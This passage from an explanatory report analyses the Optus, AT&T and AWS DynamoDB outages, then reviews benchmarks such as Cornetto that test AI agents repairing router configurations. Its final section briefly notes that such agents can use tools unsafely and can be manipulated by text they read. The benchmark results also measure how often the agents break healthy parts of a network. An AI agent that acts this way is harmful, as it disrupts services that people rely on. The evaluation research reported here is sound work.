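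*An Analysis of the Optus National Outage and Recommendations for Enhanced Regulation* (Gregory, 2023) calls the site visits surprising, because equipment for restarting devices remotely has existed for more than 30 years. Gregory expects an operator to connect its key routers to a separate, protected control network for emergencies. He concludes that Optus either had no such network or couldn't use it that morning. He wrote only weeks after the outage, with little technical information from Optus, but the site visits are good evidence for his conclusion.

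Parliament of Australia's *Risk and resiliency* reports that none of Optus's reviews had identified the risk of all 90 routers shutting down together. Optus had completed a major review of its network design in October 2023, the month before the outage. It had also simulated losing the whole of Western Australia and assessed a possible attack on an exchange in South Australia, and it ran 42 regular tests of its backup arrangements. Simulating the loss of one state shows whether equipment elsewhere can take over, but it won't reveal a setting that every state shares.

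Optus has since reconfigured its gateway routers, which connect it to other networks, so that large routing changes can't spread into its own network, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage*. The gateway is a much better place for a limit because if it rejects a flood of routes from one outside network, Optus may lose that connection, but the routers behind the gateway can keep working.

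### AT&T: three minutes from mistake to shutdown

AT&T's outage began with a mistake by its own staff, according to the *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings*, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, published in July 2024. At 2:42 am Central time on 22 February, during routine maintenance, an employee added a new network element to the live network to expand its capacity. Another employee had misconfigured the element. AT&T's rules required a colleague to review such work, but nobody did. Laboratory tests had also failed to find the error.

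The next element along the path had no controls for this kind of error, so it passed the resulting traffic further into the network. This triggered an automatic response called "protect mode", which is meant to stop a failure from spreading to other systems. Protect mode disconnected the systems that process voice calls and 5G data from the mobile towers. By 2:45 am, every device had lost those services.

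The outage affected more than 125 million devices and blocked over 92 million voice calls, including more than 25,000 calls to 911. It also cut off police, fire and ambulance crews who used FirstNet, the public safety network that AT&T operates. The US Commerce Department's inspector general judged in *February 2024 FirstNet Authority’s NPSBN Outage Raised a Significant Risk* (2024) that the outage put first responders' readiness at significant risk.

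AT&T's engineers took nearly two hours to remove the faulty element and restore the network's earlier settings. Optus took far longer to diagnose its outage, which a change on another company's network had triggered. AT&T's outage continued after the rollback because more than 125 million devices still had to reconnect.

### The re-registration surge

A phone must register with its network before it can make ordinary calls, so that the network can identify the customer and locate the phone. Normally, phones register at different times. When AT&T's engineers lifted protect mode, every phone tried at once, and the attempts far exceeded what the registration systems could handle. Phones that failed to register tried again, which added to the load.

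An invented example shows how repeated attempts can slow a recovery. Suppose 125 million phones need to register and the system can accept 10,000 a second. If the phones queued, the system would register them all in about three and a half hours. If each phone instead tried every ten minutes, and rejecting an attempt took 4% as much work as accepting one, the system would at first receive about 208,000 attempts a second. Rejections would take up 83% of its capacity, and it could register only about 1,700 phones a second. If the phones tried every five minutes, rejections alone would exceed the system's capacity, and hardly any phones would get through.

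Operators can reduce such a surge by letting phones reconnect in groups or making them wait different lengths of time before retrying. AT&T's engineers temporarily turned off access to congested systems and restarted some of them. They gave FirstNet priority and restored its infrastructure by 5:00 am. But AT&T didn't begin notifying FirstNet customers until 5:53 am, more than three hours after the outage started.

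Registrations returned to normal at 12:30 pm, nearly eight hours after the rollback. Some calls, including emergency calls, kept failing that afternoon, and AT&T took more than 12 hours to restore full service. The FCC faulted the company for configuring its network to enter protect mode without preparing for the congestion that would follow.

Optus expected a similar surge and returned traffic to its network in stages. It restored service to 99% of customers less than six hours after it found the remedy. Optus's recovery shows that an operator can plan for the surge while still repairing the original fault. Comparing it with AT&T's isn't a fair test of the two methods, because Optus had far fewer customers, and restarting equipment at 14 sites probably spread out the reconnections anyway.

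### What people did and what automation did

At AT&T, people made the configuration error and skipped the review, and automation then turned the error into a national outage in three minutes. Protect mode would not have triggered that night without the error, but a more limited automatic response might have affected far fewer customers. The FCC also found that proper controls in the next network element would have prevented the outage despite the error.

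Three minutes is too short for someone watching the network to notice a problem, understand it and intervene, but a reviewer who checks a change beforehand has much more time. The FCC concluded that an adequate review should have stopped this change. That seems likely, but the laboratory tests had missed the same error, so a review might have missed it too.

After the outage, AT&T introduced procedures to prevent maintenance from starting until the required reviews are confirmed complete. Within 48 hours, it had also searched its network for other elements that lacked the same controls and added them. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers to Implement* (2024) lists relevant industry practices, including laboratory tests, checks before and after a change, and a written plan for reversing it. All of these practices had existed for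 almost a decade or more, and the FCC judged that following them would probably have prevented or reduced the outage.

Human error is harder to see in the Optus outage, because the network could fail without anyone making a mistake that morning. Singtel was carrying out planned work, and the routers applied their limits correctly. Optus had made its mistakes earlier, by leaving unsuitable limits in place and not blocking excessive routes at its borders. Gregory classes the outage as human error for this reason. But Optus also needed a network design that could survive an overlooked setting, and the label could wrongly suggest that more careful staff would have been enough.

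### Safe for one router, unsafe for ninety

Engineers often give a machine a safe state, a condition it enters when something goes wrong. A lift stops, for example, and a gas boiler shuts off its fuel. Disconnecting can be a safe state for a router because it protects the router and its neighbours from bad data, and other routers can take over its traffic. But this works only if those other routers stay connected.

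The usual calculation of reliability depends on the same condition. Suppose that each of two routers disconnects on one day in 1,000, and either can carry all the traffic. If they disconnect independently, both will be down on the same day once in a million days, or about once in 2,700 years. But if both disconnect only when a particular flood of routes arrives, they will always go down together, once in 1,000 days, or about once in three years. That is no better than having a single router, and adding another 88 with the same limit wouldn't help.

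Even a network with plenty of spare equipment can therefore fail if all its devices react in the same way at once. Using the same model and settings everywhere makes a network easier to manage and repair, but increases this risk. Giving routers different limits would help only partly. If a third of the routers had a low limit, a moderate flood would disconnect just that third, but the rest would have to carry all the traffic, and a larger flood could still disconnect everything.

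The response can also depend on how many machines are affected, as it does when Google's controllers lose contact with switches. Each Optus edge router instead applied its own limit, regardless of how many others were disconnecting. A coordinator could allow only a few routers to disconnect at a time, but it would need a reliable connection to all of them, and the routers that had to stay connected might crash.

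A router could also reject the extra routes and keep the ones it already has. Some of those routes would gradually become outdated, and some destinations might be unreachable, but most traffic would still get through. For a national phone network, this is usually much better than disconnecting everyone.

A single network-wide response disconnected everyone on AT&T's network, whereas Optus lost about 90 routers that each reacted separately. AT&T's shutdown may have prevented further damage, and the FCC did not estimate what would have happened without it. But voice service could hardly have been worse for customers than it was in protect mode. An operator that calls such a state safe should specify what the state protects and how long customers can manage without service.

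### Why phones stayed with a network that couldn't carry calls

**A network shutdown puts emergency callers at risk.** Someone having a heart attack can't wait several hours for an engineer to restart a router. As a partial safeguard, a phone that can't use its own network can normally make an emergency call through any other network within range. Australian operators call this "camping on", and many phones show it by displaying "SOS".

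Emergency calls of this kind differ from ordinary roaming, in which a phone uses another network for all its calls and data. That network must first check with the customer's own operator that the customer is genuine. Optus couldn't answer these checks because its core was down. Optus warned that even if roaming had worked, its millions of customers would probably have overloaded the other networks. Gregory proposes a shared copy of the authentication records, which would let other networks check customers during an outage but wouldn't prevent the overload.

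A neighbouring network could probably carry a failed network's emergency calls, even if it lacked the capacity for the rest. In the AT&T outage, emergency calls made up only about one in 3,700 of the blocked voice calls.

Many emergency calls by Optus customers still failed. When Optus lost its core, its 4G and 5G towers automatically "wilted", meaning that they stopped transmitting so that phones would look for another network. But some of its 3G towers kept transmitting, although they couldn't carry calls. Optus suggested that some phones stayed on this 3G signal, so their calls to the emergency number, 000 or "Triple Zero", didn't connect. Experts who advised the government's review supported this explanation. The emergency service itself worked normally and received calls from other Optus customers whose phones had switched networks.

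AT&T's customers had a similar problem. Phones in SOS mode could reach 911 only if they had connected to another operator's tower, not one of AT&T's. AT&T's 4G equipment could still broadcast official emergency alerts, and the company received six to send during the outage, so a customer might have received a warning but been unable to call for help. In both outages, a tower that had failed completely would have been safer for emergency callers than one still partly working, provided another network covered the area.

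Optus initially underestimated the harm. It told the Senate that 228 emergency calls had failed, then corrected this to 229, and in January 2024 to at least 2,697. It blamed the undercount on an incorrect search of its records. The Australian communications regulator, ACMA, later found that 2,145 people had been unable to reach the emergency service (*Optus pays $12 million penalty for Triple Zero outage*, 2024). Optus had also failed to check on the welfare of 369 people who had tried to call. It had based those checks on its first, incomplete count.

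### What the Australian review recommended

Richard Bean, a former deputy chair of ACMA, led the government's inquiry, the Australian Government's *Review into the Optus outage of 8 November 2023* (2024). He made 18 recommendations, mainly about emergency calls and communication with customers. Several address the problems described here:

- Operators should have to wilt their towers when the towers lose contact with the core, so that other networks can carry emergency calls.
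- Every six months, operators should test the whole emergency call system, including how phones behave during different types of outage.
- Operators should be able to reach and use their network management tools remotely even when the core is down.
- A "Triple Zero custodian" should oversee the whole system, from the caller's phone to the emergency services.
- Operators should share live information about outages with the emergency services.

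The Australian Government (2024) accepted all 18 recommendations, although it wanted further consultation on the custodian and agreed only in principle to work on temporary roaming during outages. It noted that the exact circumstances might not recur, because operators were closing their 3G networks, but it still wanted clearer obligations in place by 30 June 2025. This was sensible, because AT&T's outage had shown that 4G equipment can also keep phones connected to a network that can't carry their calls.

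Wilting could, however, create a new version of the safe-state problem, because it is another automatic shutdown that can affect every tower at once. If each tower tested its connection to the core by contacting the same server, a failure of that server alone would shut down a working network. A tower should therefore confirm the loss in more than one way and wait briefly before it wilts. But a long wait would leave emergency callers unable to get through, so operators need to test the delay as well as the shutdown.

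Emergency calls can also fail without a national outage. On 18 September 2025, hundreds of them failed at Optus across South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales. Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) reports that two deaths were related to unconnected calls. An independent review found at least ten mistakes by staff of Optus and its contractor Nokia. The Nightly's *Optus triple-0 failure* reports that a "locked gateway" blocked calls and that the companies took about 13 hours to discover the problem. Of the 605 customers who initially failed to connect, only 105 eventually got through. Staff at the operations centre had received early alerts but gave them only cursory attention. Frequent automatic test calls through the emergency system would have shown more directly that people couldn't get help,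 though someone would still have had to act on the results.

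## Amazon, October 2025: address-updating software deleted a live address

Late on 19 October 2025, software at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, deleted the internet address of a database that many of AWS's other services depend on. Engineers restored the address in less than three hours, but the outage lasted almost 12 hours longer because other automated systems couldn't cope with the recovery. Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had problems, and British taxpayers couldn't use the tax authority's website, according to Gergely's *What caused the large AWS outage?*

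The AWS failure, like those at Optus and AT&T, involved conventional automation. Two copies of the same program interfered with each other in a way its designers hadn't foreseen, whereas the automation at Optus and AT&T had cut customers off by doing what engineers had configured it to do.

### The Planner and the three Enactors

The database, DynamoDB, stores data for both AWS and its customers. The fault affected the Northern Virginia region, a group of data centres that AWS divides into availability zones so that a failure in one zone leaves the others working. A program that needs DynamoDB looks up the database's name in DNS and receives the address of a load balancer, which spreads requests across many servers.

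DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). The records must change whenever AWS adds capacity, loses hardware or needs to move traffic, and no team could edit so many by hand. Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, said in a conference talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025* that each region has hundreds of load balancers with different capacities, and each needs a suitable share of the traffic. Amazon's own shops sent DynamoDB 151 million requests a second on a recent Prime Day.

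AWS divides the updating between two kinds of program. The Planner monitors the load balancers and writes plans that list which ones to use in the region and how much traffic to send to each. The Enactors apply the plans by changing records in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. If the Planner fails, no new plan appears and the addresses stay as they are, which is an example of failing static.

The Enactors have to keep working in an emergency, when AWS may need to move traffic out of a failing zone. AWS therefore runs one in each of three zones. All three do the same work, without communicating with one another and with as few other dependencies as possible. Before changing an address, an Enactor must take a lock, which is a DNS record containing that Enactor's name, so that no two change the address at the same time. The others wait and try again. Other AWS services keep such locks in DynamoDB,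 but the Enactors must be able to repair DynamoDB, so they keep theirs in Route 53.

### How an old plan replaced a new one

Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates DynamoDB's addresses in the region one by one, which can take a while if it has to wait for locks. When it finishes, it deletes plans much older than its own so that Route 53 doesn't run out of room for records.

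The table shows how this went wrong, using invented plan numbers. In this example, the clean-up deletes any plan more than 20 versions older than the one just applied.

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 101 is newer than plan 100, then waits for a lock | Idle | 100 |
| 2 | Still waiting | Checks plan 150 and applies it | 150 |
| 3 | Still waiting | Starts to delete plans older than 130 | 150 |
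| 4 | Gets the lock and applies plan 101 | Still deleting | 101 |
| 5 | Idle | Deletes plan 101 | None |

The slow Enactor made the check at step 1, when plan 100 was in force, and didn't repeat it at step 4. It therefore replaced plan 150 with the older plan 101, which the check should have prevented. The clean-up then deleted plan 101 because of its age, although it was now in use. This removed every address listed under DynamoDB's main name in the region. DNS queries for that name then returned a successful response with no addresses instead of an error.

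Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which program acts first. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) classes it as a "time-of-check to time-of-update flaw", in which the facts change between a check and the action that relies on it. Approvals for commands in radio networks can go out of date in the same way.

The lock couldn't prevent this because it controlled which Enactor could change an address at a given moment but didn't check which plan was newer. It also contributed to the delay. Howard explained that the Enactors normally fail to get a lock about equally often, but this one failed several times in a row and waited after each attempt.

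Software that runs continuously will eventually run into even very unlikely delays. If three Enactors always compete for a lock with equal chances, the probability that one of them loses all 20 attempts in a series is about 1 in 1,100. With 100 such series a day, that would happen about once every 11 days. The delay caused harm only because the clean-up also ran at the wrong moment.

The race was possible because AWS ran redundant Enactors. A single Enactor would have finished one plan before starting the next, so it couldn't have replaced a newer plan with an older one. Surfing Complexity (2025) lists five features that combined to cause the failure, all of which AWS had added for reliability: multiple Enactors, locks, clean-up, a rollback record, and updates that either succeed completely or change nothing. Removing the spare Enactors would be a poor remedy, because losing one zone could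 then stop urgent updates. But engineers need to test the copies together, including when one is far behind the others.

Repeating the check at the moment of the change would have blocked plan 101. Route 53 already supports this, since an update can require that a certain record still has its expected contents and will fail entirely if it doesn't. The Enactors used this feature to confirm that they still held the lock, and could in principle have used it to confirm which plan was in force. Preventing the clean-up from deleting a plan in use would have been a second safeguard.

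### Why the software couldn't repair itself

The Enactors apply new plans constantly, so the next one should have restored the addresses almost at once. But each update also had to set a rollback record pointing to the most recently active plan, so engineers could return to it quickly. That plan no longer existed, and the code couldn't handle a missing plan. Route 53 carries out either all of an update or none of it, so every new plan failed. The other two Enactors failed in the same way, so they couldn't restore the addresses either.

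The engineers therefore had to restore the addresses manually. DynamoDB's DNS team alone received hundreds of alarms. One pointed directly to the cause, but finding it among the others took 15 minutes. AWS had also labelled the DNS records with long random identifiers, which worked for the software but slowed down tired engineers reading them at night.

Many of the team's repair tools depended on a working Enactor, so the engineers fixed some tools before they fixed the addresses. AWS had practised for cases where the Enactors couldn't make progress, but the tools for those cases still needed an Enactor. Google's engineers had faced a similar dependency in 2019.

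### A backlog that kept itself going

Times are US Pacific time.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB's address disappeared |
| 12:38 am | Engineers identified DNS as the source |
| 2:25 am | They restored the DNS records, and the server manager began to recover |
| 2:40 am | The last stored copies of the empty DNS answer expired |
| 4:14 am | Engineers limited the server manager's incoming work and began restarting parts of it |
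| 5:28 am | The server manager had recovered |
| 5:30 am | Some load balancers began to lose connections |
| 9:36 am | Engineers disabled automatic failover for load balancers |
| 1:50 pm | New virtual machines worked normally |
| 2:20 pm | AWS's main outage ended |

About 82% of the outage came after engineers had restored the DNS records. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes a consultant, Roman Siewko, who put availability at 99.84% over the previous year and 99.95% over five years. The one-year figure equates to 14 hours of downtime, and this outage accounts for practically all of it.

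The second failure was in EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. AWS's DropletWorkflow Manager program manages EC2's physical servers. It holds a lease on each server and renews it by checking the server's state every few minutes. Those checks need DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired during the first failure. Virtual machines that were already running kept working, but AWS couldn't start new ones on a server without a lease.

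When DynamoDB recovered, the manager tried to renew the leases on a large number of servers. The work took so long that attempts timed out before they finished, and new attempts joined the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", a state in which a system is fully occupied but makes no progress.

Suppose 70,000 servers need leases, the manager processes 100 attempts a second, and an attempt expires after five minutes. In the first five minutes, the manager establishes 30,000 leases, then the other 40,000 attempts expire and 40,000 new ones join the back of the queue. If an expired attempt takes as much work as a valid one, the manager needs 400 seconds to clear the expired attempts. By then the new ones have expired too, so the manager never establishes another lease. If engineers emptied the queue and admitted 20,000 attempts at a time, each batch would take 200 seconds, and every server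 would have a lease in under 12 minutes. This example leaves out the work of maintaining existing leases.

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of a simpler case. A server could handle 10 requests a second on average and received 9.5. Clients waited nine seconds for an answer and then retried up to three times. The researchers raised the load to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, then returned it to 9.5. Ten minutes later, the queue still hadn't emptied. With about 90 requests waiting, a new one takes nine seconds to reach the front, so clients give up and retry just as the server reaches their requests. When the researchers reduced the load to eight requests a second, the system recovered quickly.

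AWS's engineers did much the same at 4:14 am. They limited incoming work and restarted some of the manager's computers, which emptied the queues. They took almost two hours to do this because they had no established recovery procedure and were trying not to make matters worse. All Things Distributed's *Standing on the shoulders of giants* (2023) shows that Amazon's engineers had understood the danger of retries for years, but they had no tested way to recover this particular system. AT&T similarly hadn't prepared for every phone to reconnect at once.

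The recovery then moved the backlog to Network Manager, the system that sends new virtual machines the settings they need to communicate. Network Manager had hours of delayed changes to process, and until 10:36 am a customer could start a virtual machine but find that it had no working connection.

### Health checks that removed healthy load balancers

The missing settings led to the third failure. AWS regularly sends test requests, called health checks, to its load balancers and the servers behind them. The health-check system stops sending traffic to any load balancer or server that fails. That night, the system brought new virtual machines into service before their network settings had arrived, so some checks failed even though the load balancers and servers were healthy.

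When a later test succeeded, the system put the equipment back into service, then removed it again at the next failure. This flapping added to the load on the health-check system and delayed its tests. The delays triggered automatic failover, which stops using the load balancers in an entire zone. Customers' connections failed where the remaining zones didn't have enough capacity.

AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 am, 82 minutes after it began. At 9:36 am engineers disabled automatic failover, so the healthy equipment returned to service and the connection errors stopped, which ended this part of the outage. They turned the safeguard on again at 2:09 pm, once EC2 had recovered.

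Route 53 guards against a similar mistake. According to AWS's documentation, it treats all records as healthy if every one fails its health check, because an application may fail the check and still be able to serve users. This safeguard doesn't help when false alarms remove only some of the equipment and the rest can't carry the load. It also couldn't have saved DynamoDB's address, because the clean-up had deleted the records.

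*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related incident at a large gaming platform. Its servers regularly sent messages to a manager program to show that they were alive. Overloaded servers failed to send some of these messages, so the manager put them to sleep and woke replacements. Servers went to sleep faster than their replacements woke, so the remaining servers had more work and became overloaded too. The researchers propose waking the replacement first and delaying the removal. The delay must be longer than the time needed to wake a server plus the interval between the manager's checks, so if waking takes 60 seconds and the manager checks every ten, it must be more than 70 seconds. They proved that the system then recovers, assuming that the overload ends as soon as enough servers are awake.

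Some other automatic responses at AWS also did harm because they relied on services that were failing:

- Redshift, a data analysis service, automatically replaced computers whose login credentials had expired. It couldn't start the replacements, so some customers' databases were unusable until 4:05 am on 21 October.
- Failed load-balancer checks caused AWS to shut down computers used by Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand. Lambda couldn't replace them promptly and had to postpone less urgent work.
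- AWS's support website switched to another region as planned, but a program that supplied account details returned wrong answers and locked out legitimate customers. The designers had arranged to bypass the program if it failed to answer, not if it answered wrongly.

### What AWS changed

AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, because the same race could have happened in any region. According to Howard, engineers completed this at 5:38 am on 20 October, before they knew exactly what the race was. The addresses then stopped changing, which AWS could manage for several days because it installs capacity well before it is needed. Engineers had a fix by 22 October, installed it in the first region by 24 October, and had the automation running everywhere by 28 October.

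AWS also announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover. Suppose three zones can each handle 50 units of traffic and demand is 90. If false alarms remove two zones, only 50 units get through, whereas a limit of one zone would allow all 90. The limit does slightly worse when two zones have really failed, because half the traffic then goes to a dead zone and 45 units get through instead of 50.

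AWS planned new tests of how EC2's server manager recovers. Earlier tests had covered operation at large scale, but a system that handles its normal load can still be unable to restart under a backlog. AWS also planned to make EC2's network-settings system accept less new work as its queue grows.

A more fundamental change is to divide DynamoDB into separate cells, each with its own DNS name and DNS management, so that one bad update can't affect a whole region. AWS had already divided other parts of DynamoDB this way, but extending this to DNS is slow because customers have to update the software they use to connect.

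Howard also considered giving urgent and routine updates separate paths. Most plans made routine changes, such as adding capacity, that could wait for hours. With fewer plans, the race condition would have stayed hidden. But a path that AWS used only in emergencies might not work when it was needed, so he left the question open.

### What formal modelling could have caught

Ordinary tests are bad at finding races because a test might run a million times without two programs acting in the harmful order. Engineers can instead write a formal model, a mathematical description of a system's possible states and steps, with rules that must always hold. Software then searches the possible sequences of steps for one that breaks a rule.

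*Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker* (Younas, 2025) presents a simplified model based on AWS's public account. Two Enactors and four plans were enough to break the rule that Enactors must never delete the active plan. The faster Enactor applied plan 4, deleted plans 1 and 2, and left plan 3 because it was recent. The slower one then applied plan 3, and the faster one resumed its clean-up and deleted plan 3, which was now active. Younas fixed the model by making the steps indivisible, so that no other Enactor could act between them.

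*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* uses a model based on Younas's to show how easily a modeller could miss the fault. The first version treated an Enactor's whole job as one uninterrupted step, so no race could occur. The race appeared only after the modeller split the job into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. Real systems separate such steps so that a slow one doesn't hold up the others.

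AWS had formal models of other parts of DynamoDB but not of this one. Howard's team built one after the outage and found that the original design was correct. Over the years, the code had come to differ slightly from that design, which introduced the race. A model made at the design stage would therefore have passed, as Surfing Complexity also points out. To catch the fault, engineers would have had to recheck the code against the model as the code changed.

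The team used Amazon Q, AWS's AI assistant, to help write the model and then compare it with the code that had been running that night. Amazon Q found the differences behind the race, but it also listed some that were only simplifications in the model. When the team used it to search the logs, it picked out a failure recorded after the outage began, which was an effect rather than the cause but still helped narrow the search. The engineers repeated the comparison on the corrected code before turning the automation back on.

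AWS has continued to combine AI with formal methods. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) presents a technique that uses AI and automated reasoning to find rare bugs in open-source software. If such tools make it practical to compare a model with the code after every change, they could catch the kind of divergence between the two that caused this outage, though engineers would still have to judge which differences matter.

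## Tests of AI agents that configure and repair networks

The programs behind the outages at Google, Optus, AT&T and AWS all followed code and settings that engineers had written in advance. AWS's Enactors had no code to handle a missing plan, so they failed the same way every time. An AI agent might have read the error, looked for the last good addresses and restored them. It might also have tried something harmful that no engineer would have expected. Researchers have started to measure how often agents succeed and how much they break, mostly on simulated or emulated networks where mistakes don't disrupt real services.

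### What a language model adds

Engineers record much of what they know about a network in prose, such as work orders, manuals and notes for the next shift. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* that language models suit network operations because they can handle both the procedures and the language of these records. The models can also choose each query based on the last answer, so an agent can try to deal with a fault that nobody wrote a rule for.

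In exchange, engineers lose predictability. They can read a rule, find the mistake in it and work out when it will do harm again, but they can't do this with a language model, which may solve a problem once and fail when only the addresses have changed. Bilal and colleagues list several other new ways to fail, including reliance on outdated evidence, unsafe use of tools and manipulation by text that the model reads.

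Pearce (2026) reports in *Autonomous networks are one thing* that most telecoms operators have so far limited agents to analysing data, identifying faults and recommending actions. Deutsche Telekom's agents go further and adjust busy radio sites by themselves. Bilal and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the research, with fairly strong evidence for agents that only read and diagnose, and much less for agents that change configurations.

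### One repair, from alarm to new configuration

A router's configuration is a text file that lists its addresses, its neighbours and its rules for accepting and passing on routes. In *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) gave agents eight tools for reading and editing these files. The invented repair below uses those tools and begins with an alarm that a branch office can't reach the company's data centre.

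1. The agent requests the list of broken requirements, which shows that router 1, at the branch, can't reach the data centre's addresses.
2. It requests a map of the network and finds that the traffic should cross a link from router 1 to router 2.
3. It reads both routers' files. Router 1 has the address 10.0.0.1 with the mask 255.255.255.0, and router 2 has 10.0.0.2 with the mask 255.255.255.252. The mask sets the range of addresses on the link, which is 256 addresses according to one router and four according to the other. Because of this mismatch, the routers don't exchange routes.
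4. It replaces router 1's mask with 255.255.255.252. The editing tool works only if the text to replace appears exactly once in the file.
5. It runs a verification program, which reports that the branch can reach the data centre again and that nothing else has stopped working.
6. It submits the new file. On a live network, software or an engineer would then load the file onto the router.

The two files alone don't show which mask is wrong. The agent could have made the masks match by widening router 2's range instead, and the link would probably have worked. But the wider range could overlap with addresses on other links, and some of their traffic could be sent to the wrong place. Step 5 should catch that, and the agent could then use another tool to restore the last verified version.

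### How network verification works

Network verification software uses a network's configurations to compute where traffic can go, without sending any. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) presents Cornetto, a benchmark that relies on a verification program called Batfish. Batfish simulates the network's forwarding decisions to work out where each router would next send traffic bound for each destination.

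Joining these steps together gives a graph for each destination. If router 1 forwards to router 2, router 2 to router 3, and router 3 connects to the data centre, then router 1 can reach the data centre. If router 2 forwarded to router 1 instead, the traffic would go round in a circle. From such graphs, software can check four kinds of property:

- **Reachability:** traffic from a given router can get to a destination.
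- **Isolation:** it can't get there, for example because a security policy forbids it.
- **Waypointing:** it always passes through a particular router on the way.
- **Load balancing:** it divides among a given number of paths.

A ping, or test message, checks one route at one moment, while verification can cover every router and destination. For Cornetto's networks, that meant checking 12,700 properties on average and 598,000 in the largest case.

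The answer is only as accurate as the program's model of the routers, and existing tools don't cover every protocol or model all behaviour accurately. Batfish's analysis of configuration files also can't diagnose brief faults or poor performance. Protogeros and colleagues checked each network only in its normal state, so a repair that would fail if a cable broke could still pass. A verifier would probably have found nothing wrong with Optus's configurations unless someone had included a flood of routes in the conditions to check.

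### Cornetto: 231 broken networks

Operators keep their configurations secret, so Protogeros and colleagues generated their own from maps of real networks. They then added 27 types of fault to them, such as a wrong neighbour number or a filter that blocks permitted traffic. They tested each type alone, as well as 50 combinations of two to eight types, chosen so that every feasible pair occurred together at least once. They applied each of these 77 sets of faults to a small, a medium and a large network, producing 231 problems on networks of 20 to 754 nodes.

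The average problem had 16,100 lines of configuration, and the faults changed about 50 of them. These changes disrupted 7% of the network's properties on average, and nearly 50% in the worst case.

Each model received the map, the list of violated properties and the configuration files. It had to name the faulty routers, explain the faults and supply all the edits in a single answer, with one retry if software couldn't read the answer. Batfish then computed how the edited network would behave.

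Let *F* be the number of violated properties that the edits restored, *U* the number still violated, and *R* the number of healthy properties that the edits broke. The benchmark uses two scores:

fix score = *F* / (*F* + *U* + *R*)

regression rate = *R* / (*F* + *U* + *R*)

Suppose a fault violates 100 properties, and a model restores 80 of them but breaks 25 others. Its fix score is 80/125, or 64%, and its regression rate is 25/125, or 20%. A repair counts as a full success only if it restores every violated property without breaking any others.

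The table gives the results for all nine models, in percent. The score for finding faulty routers falls when a model misses one or flags a healthy router. GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the explanations, and two of these three were also tested.

| Model | Finding faulty routers | Explanation | Fix score | Regression rate | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 57.8 | 8.6 | 25.5 |
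| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.7 | 70.2 | 55.4 | 11.3 | 24.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.9 | 66.7 | 47.2 | 13.9 | 18.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.7 | 65.6 | 45.4 | 5.3 | 22.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 59.8 | 64.1 | 44.2 | 3.5 | 24.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 58.1 | 60.6 | 37.2 | 5.4 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 57.5 | 58.3 | 33.9 | 12.8 | 16.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 17.1 | 45.2 | 4.5 | 4.9 | about 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15.2 | 12.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | about 1 |

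The paper lists the last two success rates as 0.03 and 0.01. These are almost certainly fractions, meaning 3% and 1%, because as percentages each would amount to less than one of the 231 problems.

GPT-5.2, the best model, fully repaired about 59 of the 231 networks. Claude 4.5 Opus fully repaired only about three fewer, although its fix score was almost 14 points lower, and it caused less than half as much new damage, as measured by regression rate. It might well be the better choice for an operator, because an engineer still has to finish a partial repair and has to deal with a new fault urgently. GPT-OSS-20B had an even lower regression rate, but it repaired almost nothing.

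All the models did worse on larger networks and on networks with several faults, where they tended to stop after finding only some of them. Models that explained a fault correctly didn't always repair it correctly. Surprisingly, the strongest models did better when given every configuration file than when given only the faulty ones, probably because a router's settings can be understood only alongside its neighbours'.

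These scores are for models that are no longer the strongest available. The success rate of about one in four was measured on unaided models of the GPT-5.2 generation. There appear to be no published Cornetto results for the leading models of late 2026, which may do much better.

### What tools changed

An engineer repairing a network would look, edit and check again rather than give a single answer. Asadli and colleagues therefore ran the same 231 problems with agents that could take up to 30 steps. They tested four models (GPT-5 mini, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 E4B) and presented the results at a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

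Averaged over the four, the agents beat the same models without tools by 12% on repair and 17% on safety. Both figures must be percentage points. GPT-5 mini's fix score rose from 33.9% to 45.2%, which is 11 points but a relative gain of a third, and the open models' fix scores rose by up to seven times, so the average relative gain could not be only 12%. Similarly, GPT-5 mini's regression rate fell from 13.3% to 4.4%, which is 9 points but a relative fall of two thirds.

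These gains came from letting the agents choose which files to read and edit them in stages. The verifier did not contribute, because the researchers used it only to score the final answers in this comparison. They measured its effect in separate runs on two of the models.

| Model | Setup | Fix score | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Single answer | 33.9% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | Agent without verifier | 45.2% | 4.4% |
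| GPT-5 mini | Agent with verifier | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | Agent with verifier and all information supplied at the start | 49.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Agent without verifier | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Agent with verifier | 20.0% | 2.9% |
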